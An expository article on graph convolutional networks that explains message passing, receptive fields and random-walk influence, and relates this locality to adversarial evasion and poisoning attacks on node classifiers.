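# Locality in graph convolutional networks: which nodes a prediction depends on, and what that means for attack and defence

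## Graph convolution, node classification and attacks on them

A graph convolutional network, or GCN, is a neural network that makes predictions about the nodes of a graph by averaging information along the graph's edges. Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced the version that most later work builds on in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, and tested it by classifying scientific papers by subject, using their words and citations. Graph neural networks, the wider family, are now used in recommendation, fraud detection, drug discovery and weather forecasting, which are among the twelve fields that Bahi (2026) surveys in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*.

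Each layer of a GCN moves information across one edge, so a two-layer network classifies a node using only the part of the graph near it. Because of this locality, a single prediction takes little compute even on a very large graph, and only some changes to the graph can help an attacker make that prediction wrong.

### Graphs and node classification

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, where each edge joins two nodes. In a citation network the nodes are papers, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. Kipf and Welling ignored the direction of citations, so every edge runs both ways. Each node has *features*, a list of numbers that describes that node alone. For a paper, the list can have one entry for each word in a fixed vocabulary, which is 1 if the word occurs in the paper and 0 if it does not.

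*Node classification* is the task of predicting a label for every node when only some of the labels are known. Cora, a citation network long used as a test case, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, 1,433 word features and seven subjects, which serve as the labels. Kipf and Welling gave their network the words and links of every paper, but the labels of only 20 papers per subject, 140 in all. The unlabelled papers are therefore in the graph during training, an arrangement called transductive learning. This matters for attacks because someone who tampers with an unlabelled paper's links may also be tampering with the training data.

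The links help because papers mostly cite papers on their own subject, a tendency known as homophily. Kipf and Welling's network classified 81.5% of Cora's test papers correctly, compared with 55.1% for the same network without averaging over neighbours, which used only each paper's words.

A small graph is enough to make the rest concrete. It has seven nodes, *t*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* and *f*, and six edges:

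```
f --- e --- c --- a --- t --- b
                  |
                  d
```

The node of interest is *t*. The *hop distance* between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them, so *a* and *b* are one hop from *t*, and *f* is four hops away. This graph has no cycles, so exactly one path joins any two nodes and every sum over paths can be done by hand.

| Node | Neighbours | Hop distance from *t* | Degree, with self-loop |
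|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | *a*, *b* | 0 | 3 |
| *a* | *t*, *c*, *d* | 1 | 4 |
| *b* | *t* | 1 | 2 |
| *c* | *a*, *e* | 2 | 3 |
| *d* | *a* | 2 | 2 |
| *e* | *c*, *f* | 3 | 3 |
| *f* | *e* | 4 | 2 |

The last column counts a node's edges plus one for its *self-loop*, an edge from the node to itself. The self-loop is included because of how a GCN layer works.

### One layer, and then two

A GCN keeps a *state* for every node, a list of numbers that starts out as the node's features and changes from layer to layer. It changes through *message passing*, in which every node simultaneously combines its own state with its neighbours' states. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) gives a general form of this step that covers at least eight earlier models. One function computes a message from each neighbour's state, a sum collects the messages, and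 a second function combines the sum with the node's old state.

In a GCN both functions are simple. The self-loop makes each node its own neighbour, so that its old state enters the average along with everyone else's. The message from node *u* to node *v* is the state of *u*, scaled by a number that depends only on the two degrees. Kipf and Welling's layer is

$$h'_v = \sigma\Big(W \sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\deg(v)\,\deg(u)}}\; h_u\Big)$$

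Here $h_u$ is the state of *u* before the layer, $h'_v$ is the state of *v* after it, and $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of *v*. The network learns the matrix $W$ in training. The function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately; the usual choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The scaling factor $1/\sqrt{\deg(v)\deg(u)}$ is called the *symmetric normalisation*, and its degrees include the self-loop.

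Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, used a plainer rule. They wanted a network that could label nodes it had never met in training, such as new posts on Reddit, and one variant of it takes an ordinary mean:

$$h'_v = \sigma\Big(W \cdot \frac{1}{\deg(v)} \sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} h_u\Big)$$

This is the *mean normalisation*. Hamilton and colleagues describe the difference from Kipf and Welling's symmetric rule as a minor constant, and it is minor on many nodes. At *t*, the mean gives *t*, *a* and *b* a weight of 1/3 each. The symmetric rule also gives *t* 1/3, but it gives *a* $1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.29, and *b* $1/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.41. So *b*, which has no other links, gets somewhat more weight than *a*, which has two others.

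The gap between the two rules widens when linked nodes have very different degrees. If a node's only link goes to a hub with a hundred links, the mean gives the hub a weight of 0.5, while the symmetric rule gives it about 0.07. The symmetric rule also gives *b* the same weight in the update of *t* as *t* has in the update of *b*, whereas under the mean these weights are 1/3 and 1/2 respectively.

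*Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the two rules one after the other, which makes them easy to compare. Its symmetric formula leaves the self-loop out of the degrees, whereas Kipf and Welling's original counts it. The numbers above follow the original.

Some normalisation is necessary because nodes with many links would otherwise dominate every sum they enter. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 200 architectures into a common scheme and distinguishes where information moves from what information moves. In a GCN, the graph's edges and degrees alone determine where information moves, while the trained weights $W$ determine what moves. An attacker who adds or cuts an edge therefore changes where information moves.

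Stacking two layers gives the usual model. It is easiest to write for all nodes at once. Let $X$ be the table of features, one row per node, and let $\hat A$ be the table of weights, whose entry in row *v* and column *u* is $1/\sqrt{\deg(v)\deg(u)}$ if *u* is *v* or a neighbour of *v*, and zero otherwise. Then

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})\;W^{(1)}\big)$$

The learned matrices are now on the right because the states are rows. Softmax turns each row of scores into probabilities that add up to one, so row *t* of $Z$ holds the network's probability that node *t* belongs to each class.

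To classify *t* in the example graph, the first layer gives *a* a new state mixed from *a*, *t*, *c* and *d*, gives *b* one mixed from *b* and *t*, and gives *t* one mixed from *t*, *a* and *b*. The second layer mixes these three new states and converts the result into class scores. Each layer covers one hop, so information from *c* and *d* reaches *t* through *a*, but information from *e* and *f* does not reach it.

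Training adjusts $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ to make the known labels as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of $-\ln Z_{v,c_v}$ over the labelled nodes, where $c_v$ is the true class of *v*. On Cora, Kipf and Welling used first-layer states of 16 numbers, which gives 23,040 learned weights in total. That number would be the same if Cora had a million papers, because every node uses the same two matrices. They got their best results on citation networks with two or three layers, and two became the usual choice.

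### Why anyone would tamper with a graph

Many of these networks are used where somebody profits from a wrong answer. In a payment network, the nodes are accounts, the edges are payments, and the classifier has to separate fraudulent accounts from honest ones. Fraudsters respond by connecting their accounts to legitimate ones. Bahi calls this camouflage and explains that it works on an ordinary graph network because averaging over all neighbours alike dilutes the signs of fraud. Adding an edge takes no special skill here, since a new account or a small payment is enough.

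*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of deliberate attacks on networks of this kind. Its motivating examples are spammers who plant false information in social networks, people who add or remove fake friendships, and fraudsters who hijack a few accounts and alter them to change the classifier's prediction for another account they do not control. The last case has no counterpart in image or text classification.

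How much freedom a real attacker has is debatable, and research tends to assume a lot. On a social network, anyone can send a friend request, but deleting a friendship between two strangers requires access to one of their accounts or to the platform's database. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) objects that attacks on existing edges need permission to modify the graph and can easily trigger alarms, and instead studies attackers who insert new nodes. Bahi considers robustness a central concern where there is an actual adversary, as in fraud, and a more theoretical one elsewhere.

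### The vocabulary of attacks

The *target node*, *t* in the example graph, is the node whose prediction the attacker wants to change. Some attacks have no target node and aim to lower accuracy across the whole test set. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) classes these as non-targeted attacks.

Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target from the nodes the attacker can manipulate. In a *direct attack*, the attacker changes the target's own edges or features. For example, a fraudster would add an edge *t*–*f* to disguise an account he owns. In an *influencer attack*, the attacker changes only other nodes, for instance by taking over *c* and cutting *a*–*c*. An edge has two ends, so it is simplest to count any change to an edge at *t* as direct, whoever makes it.

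The *budget* is the number of changes the attacker may make. Zügner and colleagues count each edge added or removed as one change, and each feature entry flipped as one, so cutting *t*–*b* and adding *t*–*f* uses two. Their main experiments set the budget at the target's number of links plus two, because well-connected nodes are harder to attack. An attacker on *t* therefore gets four changes. This is a large allowance, since it always covers cutting every link the target has and adding two new ones. The altered graph also had to keep nearly the same degree distribution as the original, so that the tampering would not show up in the graph's statistics.

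Timing makes the next distinction. Suppose the network finished training last week, and somebody adds *t*–*f* today. The learned weights stay as they were, and only the graph that they act on is different. This is *evasion*. If *t*–*f* was already in place when training began, the network fitted its weights to the altered graph, and the attack is *poisoning*. Zügner and colleagues state the attacker's problem in a form that covers both:

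$$\max_{G'}\;\max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}}\;\big(\ln Z_{t,c} - \ln Z_{t,c_{\text{old}}}\big), \qquad Z = f_\theta(G')$$

The attacker looks for a graph $G'$ within the budget that maximizes the probability of some wrong class *c* for *t* relative to the original class $c_{\text{old}}$. In an evasion attack, the weights $\theta$ are trained on the clean graph, but in a poisoning attack they are trained on $G'$. The poisoning attacker therefore has to predict how each change would affect training, which is much harder to compute.

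Zügner and colleagues nonetheless considered poisoning the realistic case for a citation network, where the model trains on a graph that already contains the nodes to be classified, along with any changes an attacker has made. The difference between poisoning and evasion also matters for locality, because poisoning can change the weights, which all nodes share. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still sorts attacks by whether they change features or structure and then by whether they are evasion or poisoning, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) reports evasion and poisoning separately.

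The *classification margin* measures how close an attack is to succeeding. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong classes. If the network gives *t* probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the margin is 0.3. If an attack changes the probabilities to 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1, the margin becomes −0.2, and the negative sign means *t* is now misclassified. The margin can also be negative without an attack, because the network misclassifies some nodes in the original graph.

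Finally, an attacker often cannot see inside the network under attack, and even one who can will find it awkward to search, because edges are either present or absent and there is no small step between the two. The way around both problems is a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that the attacker trains and attacks in place of the real one, in the hope that the same changes will fool both. Zügner and colleagues got theirs by deleting the ReLU from the two-layer GCN. The two learned matrices then merge into one, $W$, and the class scores become

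$$\hat A^2 X W$$

With $W$ trained once and then held fixed, the attacker can compute exactly how each possible edge change would affect the scores of *t*, make the best change, and repeat until the budget runs out. The graph affects those scores only through row *t* of $\hat A^2$, which has one entry for each node. In the example graph, the entries for *e* and *f* are zero.

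## The receptive field: which nodes can matter at all

The values for *e* and *f* are zero because a network with *k* layers cannot use the features of any node more than *k* hops from the node it classifies. The *receptive field* of a node is the set of nodes and edges that can affect its prediction. With two layers, the receptive field of *t* contains the features of *t*, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

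### Why k layers reach k hops

With the graph and the trained weights held fixed, the state of every node after $\ell$ layers depends only on the features of nodes within $\ell$ hops of it. The proof goes layer by layer.

Before the first layer, a node's state is its own features, so the claim holds for $\ell = 0$. Now suppose that after $\ell$ layers, every node's state depends only on features within $\ell$ hops of that node. The next layer computes the new state of *v* only from the old states of *v* and its neighbours. Each neighbour *u* is one edge from *v*, so every node within $\ell$ hops of *u* is within $\ell + 1$ hops of *v*. The claim therefore also holds after $\ell + 1$ layers.

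Navuluru and colleagues prove the same bound for their common layer scheme and state its conditions. Messages may pass only between linked nodes, the weight on an edge may depend only on that edge and its two ends, and each node must finish its update independently of the others. Their counterexample is a layer that multiplies every node's state by the sum of all the states in the graph. Each node receives a message only from itself, but the bound fails after one layer because the sum includes every node's features. A GCN meets the conditions because its weights depend only on the degrees of the two linked nodes.

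### The limit in matrix form

The (*v*, *u*) entry of $\hat A^2$ is the sum of $\hat A_{vw}\hat A_{wu}$ over all nodes *w*. A term survives only if *v* to *w* and *w* to *u* are both edges or self-loops, so each surviving term is a two-step walk from *v* to *u*. The same holds for any power:

$$(\hat A^k)_{vu} = \sum_{v = w_0, w_1, \dots, w_k = u}\; \prod_{i=1}^{k} \hat A_{w_{i-1} w_i}$$

This entry is zero exactly when *u* is more than *k* hops from *v*. If *u* is more than *k* hops away, no walk of *k* steps reaches it. If *u* is *d* ≤ *k* hops away, a walk can follow the shortest path and take the remaining *k* − *d* steps on self-loops. All the weights are positive, so no other walk can cancel its contribution.

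*Geometry-Aware Operator Families for Structured Representation Learning* (2026) proves, for products of different layer matrices, that an entry is zero when there is no corresponding walk. The converse needs the positive weights and the self-loops. Without self-loops, every two-step walk from *t* in the example graph ends at *t*, *c* or *d*, so the entry for *a* is zero even though *a* is a neighbour of *t*.

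Let $\hat M$ be the counterpart of $\hat A$ under the mean normalisation. It allows the same walks, so its powers have zeros in the same places. The other entries differ by a factor that follows from an identity in the proofs of Navuluru and colleagues:

$$(\hat A^k)_{vu} = \sqrt{\frac{\deg(v)}{\deg(u)}}\;(\hat M^k)_{vu}$$

For the linear surrogate, these matrices describe the dependence on features exactly. For a network with ReLU, a zero entry still guarantees that *u* cannot affect *v*, by the induction above. But *u* may have no effect even when the entry is positive, because ReLU may output zero along every walk from *u*, or the learned weights may map its features to zero.

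### Features and edges have different fields

The induction held the graph fixed, so it covers only changes to features. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) identifies, for each prediction, the nodes whose features can affect it and the node pairs where adding or removing an edge can affect it. If none of those features or edges change, the prediction stays the same.

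Working backwards from *t* shows which edges can affect its prediction. A two-layer network needs the first-layer states of *t*, *a* and *b*, but not those of *c* and *d*. In general, a *k*-layer network has to compute states only for nodes within *k* − 1 hops of the target. Under the mean normalisation, an edge can therefore matter only if at least one of its ends lies within *k* − 1 hops. The symmetric normalisation also uses the degree of every contributing node, including those *k* hops away. Their degrees count all their edges, even those that lead out of the field, so an edge can matter if at least one of its ends lies within *k* hops.

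| Layers | Nodes whose features can affect *t* | Edges that can affect *t*, mean | Edges that can affect *t*, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *t*, *a*, *b* | *t*–*a*, *t*–*b* | *t*–*a*, *t*–*b*, *a*–*c*, *a*–*d* |
| 2 | *t*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *t*–*a*, *t*–*b*, *a*–*c*, *a*–*d* | *t*–*a*, *t*–*b*, *a*–*c*, *a*–*d*, *c*–*e* |
| 3 | *t*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* | all except *e*–*f* | all six |

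Take the two-layer network and delete *c*–*e*. The features of *c* reach *t* along a single walk, through *a*. Under the mean normalisation, *a* gives *c* a weight of 1/4 and *t* gives *a* a weight of 1/3, so *c* has a weight of 1/12, or 0.083, in the output of *t*. The degree of *c* appears in neither factor, and the deletion leaves *t* exactly as it was. Under the symmetric normalisation, the weight of *c* before and after the deletion is

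$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3\cdot 4}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\cdot 3}} = \frac{1}{12} \approx 0.083 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{3\cdot 4}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\cdot 2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{96}} \approx 0.102$$

The degree of *c* has fallen from 3 to 2, which increases its weight at *t* by 22%, regardless of the features of *e*. Adding an edge at *c* would reduce that weight.

The difference matters when cutting out a piece of the graph to study one node. *KGPFN* (2026), which presents a model for graphs of facts with many types of edge, proves the *k*-hop limit for that model and takes the field to be the nodes within reach and the edges among them. This is enough for that model because each update uses only node states and edge types. For a symmetric GCN on the example graph, the same cut would drop *c*–*e* and give 0.102 instead of the full graph's 0.083, unless the original degrees were kept.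 Under the mean normalisation, the cut can include edges that don't matter, since an edge between *c* and *d* would be inside the piece but would not affect *t*.

The receptive field also depends on the graph's edges. Adding *t*–*f* would put *f* one hop from *t* and *e* two hops away, so a two-layer network would reach all seven nodes. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore define the field as everything that could affect the prediction in any graph the attacker can produce. If the attacker can add edges anywhere, the field is the whole graph, even for two layers. If the attacker can only delete edges, the field is the original one, because deleting edges never shortens a distance.

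### Reach, use and need

A node inside the receptive field can still have little effect on the prediction. In row *t* of $\hat A^2$, the entry for *t* itself is 0.36 and the entry for *c* is 0.083, but each node's effect also depends on the weights learned in training.

The *k*-hop limit applies only to what a trained network can use when it makes a prediction. Nodes outside the receptive field may still have influenced the weights during training, which is how poisoning can affect a prediction from more than *k* hops away.

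A task may depend on nodes that the network cannot reach. Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, call the distance over which a task needs information its *problem radius*. A network with fewer layers than that suffers from *under-reaching*. Suppose that the correct label of *t* depends on a single 0 or 1 in the features of *f*, and that nothing else in the graph indicates its value. A two-layer network returns the same probabilities for *t* whether the value is 0 or 1, so it gets one of the two cases wrong. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) stresses that no choice of weights or width can fix under-reaching, but that adding enough layers removes it completely. The example needs four layers.

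A network with four layers can use *f*, but learning to do so is not easy. *HOPPER* (2026) points out that each further hop adds another learned transformation, and that long chains of these are hard to train. Alon and Yahav tested networks on binary trees in which the root had to pick out the right leaf. The networks had one more layer than the depth of the tree, so under-reaching could not be the problem. The GCN fitted its training data perfectly up to depth three, but reached only 70% accuracy on it at depth four. Their explanation is that the information from all the leaves has to fit into one state of fixed length.

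A task can have a large radius even on a highly homophilous graph. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and More*, describe a graph where each node is labelled by whether it lies more than five hops from one chosen node. Nearly all neighbours share a label, but a GCN with only a few layers cannot label every node correctly. By contrast, Alon and Yahav count subject classification in citation networks among the short-range tasks, which fits Kipf and Welling's best results with two or three layers.

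One remedy for under-reaching is to connect every pair of nodes. Alon and Yahav did this in only the last layer of existing networks that predict properties of molecules, which cut the error on a set of about 130,000 molecules by 42%. *Adaptive Message Passing* (2023) argues that such a layer improves results without really solving the problem, and lets the model learn its own depth instead. Both approaches also help an attacker, because a larger receptive field offers more places from which to change a prediction, and a fully connected layer removes the *k*-hop limit altogether.

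A network can also gain layers without enlarging its receptive field. *Decoupling the Depth and Scope of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) runs a network of, say, five layers on a small subgraph that holds only some of the nodes within two or three hops of the target node. The extra layers process this subgraph more thoroughly, but nodes outside it cannot affect the prediction. The number of layers therefore sets an upper limit on the receptive field, and designers can choose to stay well below it.

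### How fast the field grows

Chen, Zhu and Song (2017), in *Stochastic Training of Graph Convolutional Networks with Variance Reduction*, calculated the average number of neighbours at one and two hops in six graphs. Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are citation networks, NELL is a graph of facts, PPI links interacting proteins, and Reddit links posts.

| Graph | Nodes | One hop | Two hops | Two hops as share of all nodes |
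|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4 | 15 | 0.5% |
| Cora | 2,708 | 5 | 37 | 1.4% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 6 | 60 | 0.3% |
| NELL | 65,755 | 5 | 1,597 | 2.4% |
| PPI | 14,755 | 31 | 970 | 6.6% |
| Reddit | 232,965 | 101 | 10,858 | 4.7% |

On Citeseer, PPI and Reddit, the two-hop figure is close to the square of the one-hop figure, as if each neighbour added the same number of new nodes. NELL's nodes average five neighbours, fewer than PubMed's, but reach 1,597 nodes at two hops, so some of those neighbours must be hubs with very many links.

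Chen and colleagues, like Alon and Yahav, describe the receptive field's growth as exponential in the number of layers, which is right for graphs that branch like trees but not for all graphs. On a large square grid, the field has 5, 13 and 25 nodes after one, two and three layers, which is quadratic growth. The number of walks does grow exponentially on a grid. With self-loops, there are five choices at every step, so 125 three-step walks lead to those 25 nodes. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica separate the two counts for this reason. In one of their small examples, three layers produce 24 entries in the tree of messages but a field of only nine nodes.

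If every hop multiplies the receptive field by *b*, the field holds about $b^k$ nodes after *k* hops and fills a graph of *N* nodes after roughly $\ln N / \ln b$ hops. Network scientists call a graph *small-world* when the typical distance between its nodes grows only logarithmically with its size. For Reddit, *b* = 101 gives 2.7 hops, so a third layer could take in most of the graph. For Cora, *b* = 5 gives about five hops. Neighbourhoods overlap, so the true numbers will be somewhat higher.

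Hubs shorten the distances further, because any two neighbours of a hub are at most two hops apart. Iwata, Laurmaa and Hisano (2026), in *No Data Is Not No Risk*, measured the effect in an ownership graph of 11.4 million firms and other legal entities, which they used to predict misconduct. Of the firms without a recorded incident, 22.5% lie within two hops of a firm that has one, and 92.4% lie within three. Without paths through the 230 entities that have 1,000 or more neighbours, the share within three hops is only 26.4%, and the share at any distance is at most 28.5%.

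Iwata and colleagues chose three layers on this evidence, but the 92.4% measures the combined reach of almost 23,000 firms with incidents. The median neighbourhood of a single entity has 6 nodes at one hop, 122 at two and 3,029 at three, which is less than 0.03% of the graph. With three layers, almost no other firm can influence the prediction for a typical firm. On Reddit, by contrast, a third layer could leave very few nodes outside the receptive field.

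## Influence inside the receptive field and why it falls with distance

Once the receptive field takes in most of a graph, as it could on Reddit with a third layer, it matters less whether a node lies inside the field than how strongly the prediction responds to it. Xu and colleagues measured that response with derivatives. The *influence* of node *u* on node *v* adds up how much every entry of *v*'s final state changes per small change in every feature of *u*:

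$$I(v,u) = \sum_{i,j} \left| \frac{\partial h^{(k)}_{v,i}}{\partial x_{u,j}} \right|$$

Here $x_{u,j}$ is the *j*-th feature of *u*, and $h^{(k)}_{v,i}$ is the *i*-th entry of the state of *v* after *k* layers. The *influence distribution* of *v* is each node's influence on *v* divided by the total over all nodes, so the values sum to one.

A feature that can only be 0 or 1 cannot change by a small amount. For such features, Bianchi (2026), in *Reachability is not enough*, swaps in another permitted value and measures how much the output changes.

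The derivatives also hold the trained weights fixed. *Can Graph Foundation Models Generalize Over Architecture?* (2026) separates the extra term that comes from refitting the weights to the changed features, and drops it because refitting adds no new path through the graph. Holding the weights fixed suits evasion attacks, but this measure of influence misses any effect that poisoning has through the weights.

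### Influence as a random walk

Under the mean normalisation, influence spreads like a random walk. The walker starts at *v* and at each step either stays put or moves to a neighbour, with the same probability for every option. Xu and colleagues proved that if every path through the network's ReLU units is active with the same probability $\rho$, the influence distribution of a *k*-layer GCN equals, in expectation, the distribution of the walker's position after *k* steps.

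The proof applies the chain rule one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies the derivative by an averaging weight 1/deg, by the learned matrix $W$, and by a pattern of zeros and ones that records which ReLU units are on. Multiplying out gives one term for each *k*-step walk from *v* to *u*. Averaging over the on-off patterns then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(k)}_v}{\partial x_u}\right] = \rho\; W_k \cdots W_1\; (\hat M^k)_{vu}$$

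where $\hat M$ is the table of mean-normalisation weights. Only the last factor depends on *u*, so everything else cancels on division by the total. What remains is $(\hat M^k)_{vu}$, the probability that a walker who starts at *v* stands at *u* after *k* steps.

In the example graph, a walker starting at *t* first stays at *t* or moves to *a* or *b*, each with probability 1/3. The table groups the two-step walks by this middle node and gives their probabilities in thirty-sixths.

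| Node | Hops from *t* | Through *t* | Through *a* | Through *b* | Influence on *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | 0 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13/36 |
| *b* | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10/36 |
| *a* | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7/36 |
| *c* | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3/36 |
| *d* | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3/36 |
| *e*, *f* | 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Node *b* has more influence than *a* because *b*'s only neighbour is *t*. A walker at *b* can only stay there or return to *t*, while a walker at *a* may leave for *c* or *d*.

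Symmetric normalisation changes the shares a little. If we rescale each entry by the square root of the degree ratio, as in the identity from the previous section, and divide by the new total, the shares become 34% for *t*, 32% for *b*, 16% for *a*, 10% for *d* and 8% for *c*. Xu and colleagues consider the difference small, especially when the two nodes have similar degrees.

### How far the theorem can be trusted

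Real ReLU units don't switch on and off with equal probability along every path. All walks through *a* share the units at *a*, so turning those units off blocks all of these walks at once. Suppose every hidden unit at *a* outputs zero and every unit at *t* and *b* is on. The "through *a*" column then becomes zero, *c* and *d* lose all their influence, and the shares become 10/24 for *t*, 10/24 for *b* and 4/24 for *a*. Which units are on depends on the features, so the true influence distribution varies from input to input around the one in the table.

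The proof averages derivatives with their signs, while influence adds up their absolute values, so contributions that cancel in the average do not cancel in the influence. The theorem is therefore exact for the average derivative and only approximate for the average influence. A linear network, such as the surrogate of Zügner and colleagues, has no ReLU patterns to average over, so its influence distribution is exactly row *v* of $\hat M^k$, or the rescaled row of $\hat A^k$ under the symmetric normalisation.

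Xu and colleagues checked whether the assumption does much harm in practice by comparing heat maps of influence in trained GCNs with heat maps of the random walk from the same node. The two looked alike. The same was true for GCNs with residual connections, which add each node's old state to its new one, once the walk was given a higher chance of staying at its current node. But the comparison was by eye and covered only a few nodes, so it is better evidence for the general shape of the distribution than for any node's exact share of influence.

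### One node's share and the share of a whole distance

In the example, the influence of individual nodes falls with distance from *t*, and both one-hop nodes have more influence than either two-hop node. The total influence at each distance rises and then falls, from 13/36 for *t* itself to 17/36 for the two nodes one hop away and 6/36 for the two nodes two hops away. The neighbours have a larger total than *t* because there are two of them.

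Near a hub, more distant nodes can have more total influence than closer ones. Suppose a node's only link goes to a hub with a hundred links. In a two-layer network, the node and the hub each have 25.5% of the influence. The hub's other 99 neighbours, all two hops away, have 0.5% each but 49% together, nearly twice the share of the node's own features.

A single node can also have more influence than a node closer to the target. If a target has ten neighbours, each linked only to the target and to the same further node *w*, then ten two-step walks lead from the target to *w*. After two layers, *w* has 30% of the influence on the target, about eight times the 3.9% that each neighbour has.

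Influence therefore tends strongly, though not always, to fall with distance, because the shares of influence always sum to one while the number of nodes dividing them usually grows with every hop. In a *k*-layer network, nearby nodes are also reached by walks that stay in place or double back, whereas a node exactly *k* hops away is reached only by walks that move outward at every step.

### Deep networks and dense regions

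Adding layers extends the receptive field much faster than it extends influence. On a long path of nodes, a 20-layer GCN can use 41 nodes, 20 on each side of the target. But a walker who steps left, steps right or stays put with equal probability typically ends up only about four hops from the start. Only one walk reaches each node 20 hops away, with probability $3^{-20}$, or about 3 in 10 billion. Bianchi proves that on ordinary graphs, *T* steps of averaging with non-negative weights spread influence over roughly $\sqrt{T}$ hops, so doubling the range takes about four times as many steps. Filters that combine positive and negative contributions can reach a given range in a number of steps nearly proportional to it.

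Densely connected regions behave in the opposite way. In an *expander*, a graph in which every group of nodes has many links to the rest, a walk becomes nearly uniform after a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size. Xu and colleagues give an example from the Google Plus social network, where a walk that starts in the dense core quickly covers almost the whole graph, while one that starts in a tree-like outer part stays among a few nodes for several steps and spreads suddenly once it reaches the core. Two nodes in one graph can therefore have very different influence distributions under the same network.

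Even two layers can spread influence thinly. The average Reddit post has about 10,900 nodes within two hops, so a node's average share of the influence is below 0.01%. Distance hardly helps to rank these nodes, because almost all of them are equally far away and have similarly little influence.

As the number of layers grows, the walk with self-loops on any connected graph approaches a distribution that doesn't depend on the starting node, in which each node's share is proportional to its degree. In the example graph the degrees sum to 19, so the shares tend to 3/19 for *t*, 4/19 for *a* and 2/19 for *f*. A very deep GCN would give *a* more influence on *t* than *t* has on itself, and *f*, four hops away, would have two thirds of *t*'s share.

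Xu and colleagues responded by letting the output layer use the states from every layer, which mixes walks of different lengths in proportions that can vary by node. On Cora, their best version used six layers and reached 89.6% accuracy, against 88.2% for a two-layer GCN. On Citeseer, the best version used one layer and gained one percentage point. Three random splits are weak evidence for gains of that size, but the depths fit the theory because extra layers helped only when the output could still use the early ones.

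### Bounds on sensitivity

The random-walk theorem describes an average over ReLU patterns. The same chain rule also gives an upper limit that holds for every input. The derivative of ReLU is at most one, and a matrix can lengthen a vector by at most a factor $\lVert W\rVert$, its norm. For a GCN this gives

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h^{(k)}_v}{\partial x_u} \right\rVert \;\le\; \lVert W_k\rVert \cdots \lVert W_1\rVert \; (\hat A^k)_{vu}$$

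and the same with $\hat M$ under the mean normalisation. Jake Topping and colleagues published a bound of this kind in 2022, and Francesco Di Giovanni and colleagues another in 2023. Taha, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Topological Message-Passing with Relational Structures*, extend both to networks that also pass messages between triangles and larger groups of nodes. In each version, constants from the learned functions multiply an entry of a matrix power that depends only on the graph. A small entry guarantees a weak response, but a large entry does not guarantee a strong one.

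Di Giovanni and colleagues also derived a bound in which distance appears explicitly. Attali, Pernelle and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing*, give it for two nodes *r* hops apart and a network with *r* + *k* layers:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_v}{\partial x_u} \right\rVert \;\le\; C_k\;\gamma_{r+k}(v,u)\left(\frac{2\,c\,w\,p}{d_{\min}}\right)^{r}$$

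Here $\gamma_{r+k}(v,u)$ counts the walks between the nodes, *c* is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for ReLU), *w* bounds the learned weights, *p* is the length of a state, and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest degree. If the bracketed term is below one and there are few walks, sensitivity must fall exponentially with distance. Keeping that term below one is demanding, because with states of length 16, *w* must be less than 1/32 of the smallest degree. Above that, the bound allows sensitivity to grow with distance.

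Both bounds depend on the number of walks between the two nodes, which is low when every walk must pass through a *bottleneck*, a few edges between two larger parts of the graph. Topping and colleagues located bottlenecks by giving each edge a curvature score. For an edge that lies on no triangle or four-node cycle, and whose ends have $d_i$ and $d_j$ links (at least two each), the score is $2/d_i + 2/d_j - 2$. In the example graph, *t*–*a* and *a*–*c* score −1/3 and *c*–*e* scores 0. An edge between two hubs with a hundred links each scores −1.96, close to the minimum of −2, because messages from about two hundred nodes share that edge.

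*Effective resistance* depends on the whole graph instead of one edge. It is the electrical resistance between two nodes if every edge is a one-ohm resistor, and it is lower when more or shorter paths connect them. Between *t* and *f* there is one path of four edges, so the resistance is 4. Adding *t*–*f* would create a second path of length 1 and reduce the resistance to 1/(1/4 + 1), or 0.8. Resistance is proportional to the commute time, the average number of steps that a random walk takes to go from one node to the other and back. Without self-loops, the new edge would reduce that time from 48 steps to about 11. Mitchell Black and colleagues proved in 2023 that high resistance limits sensitivity.

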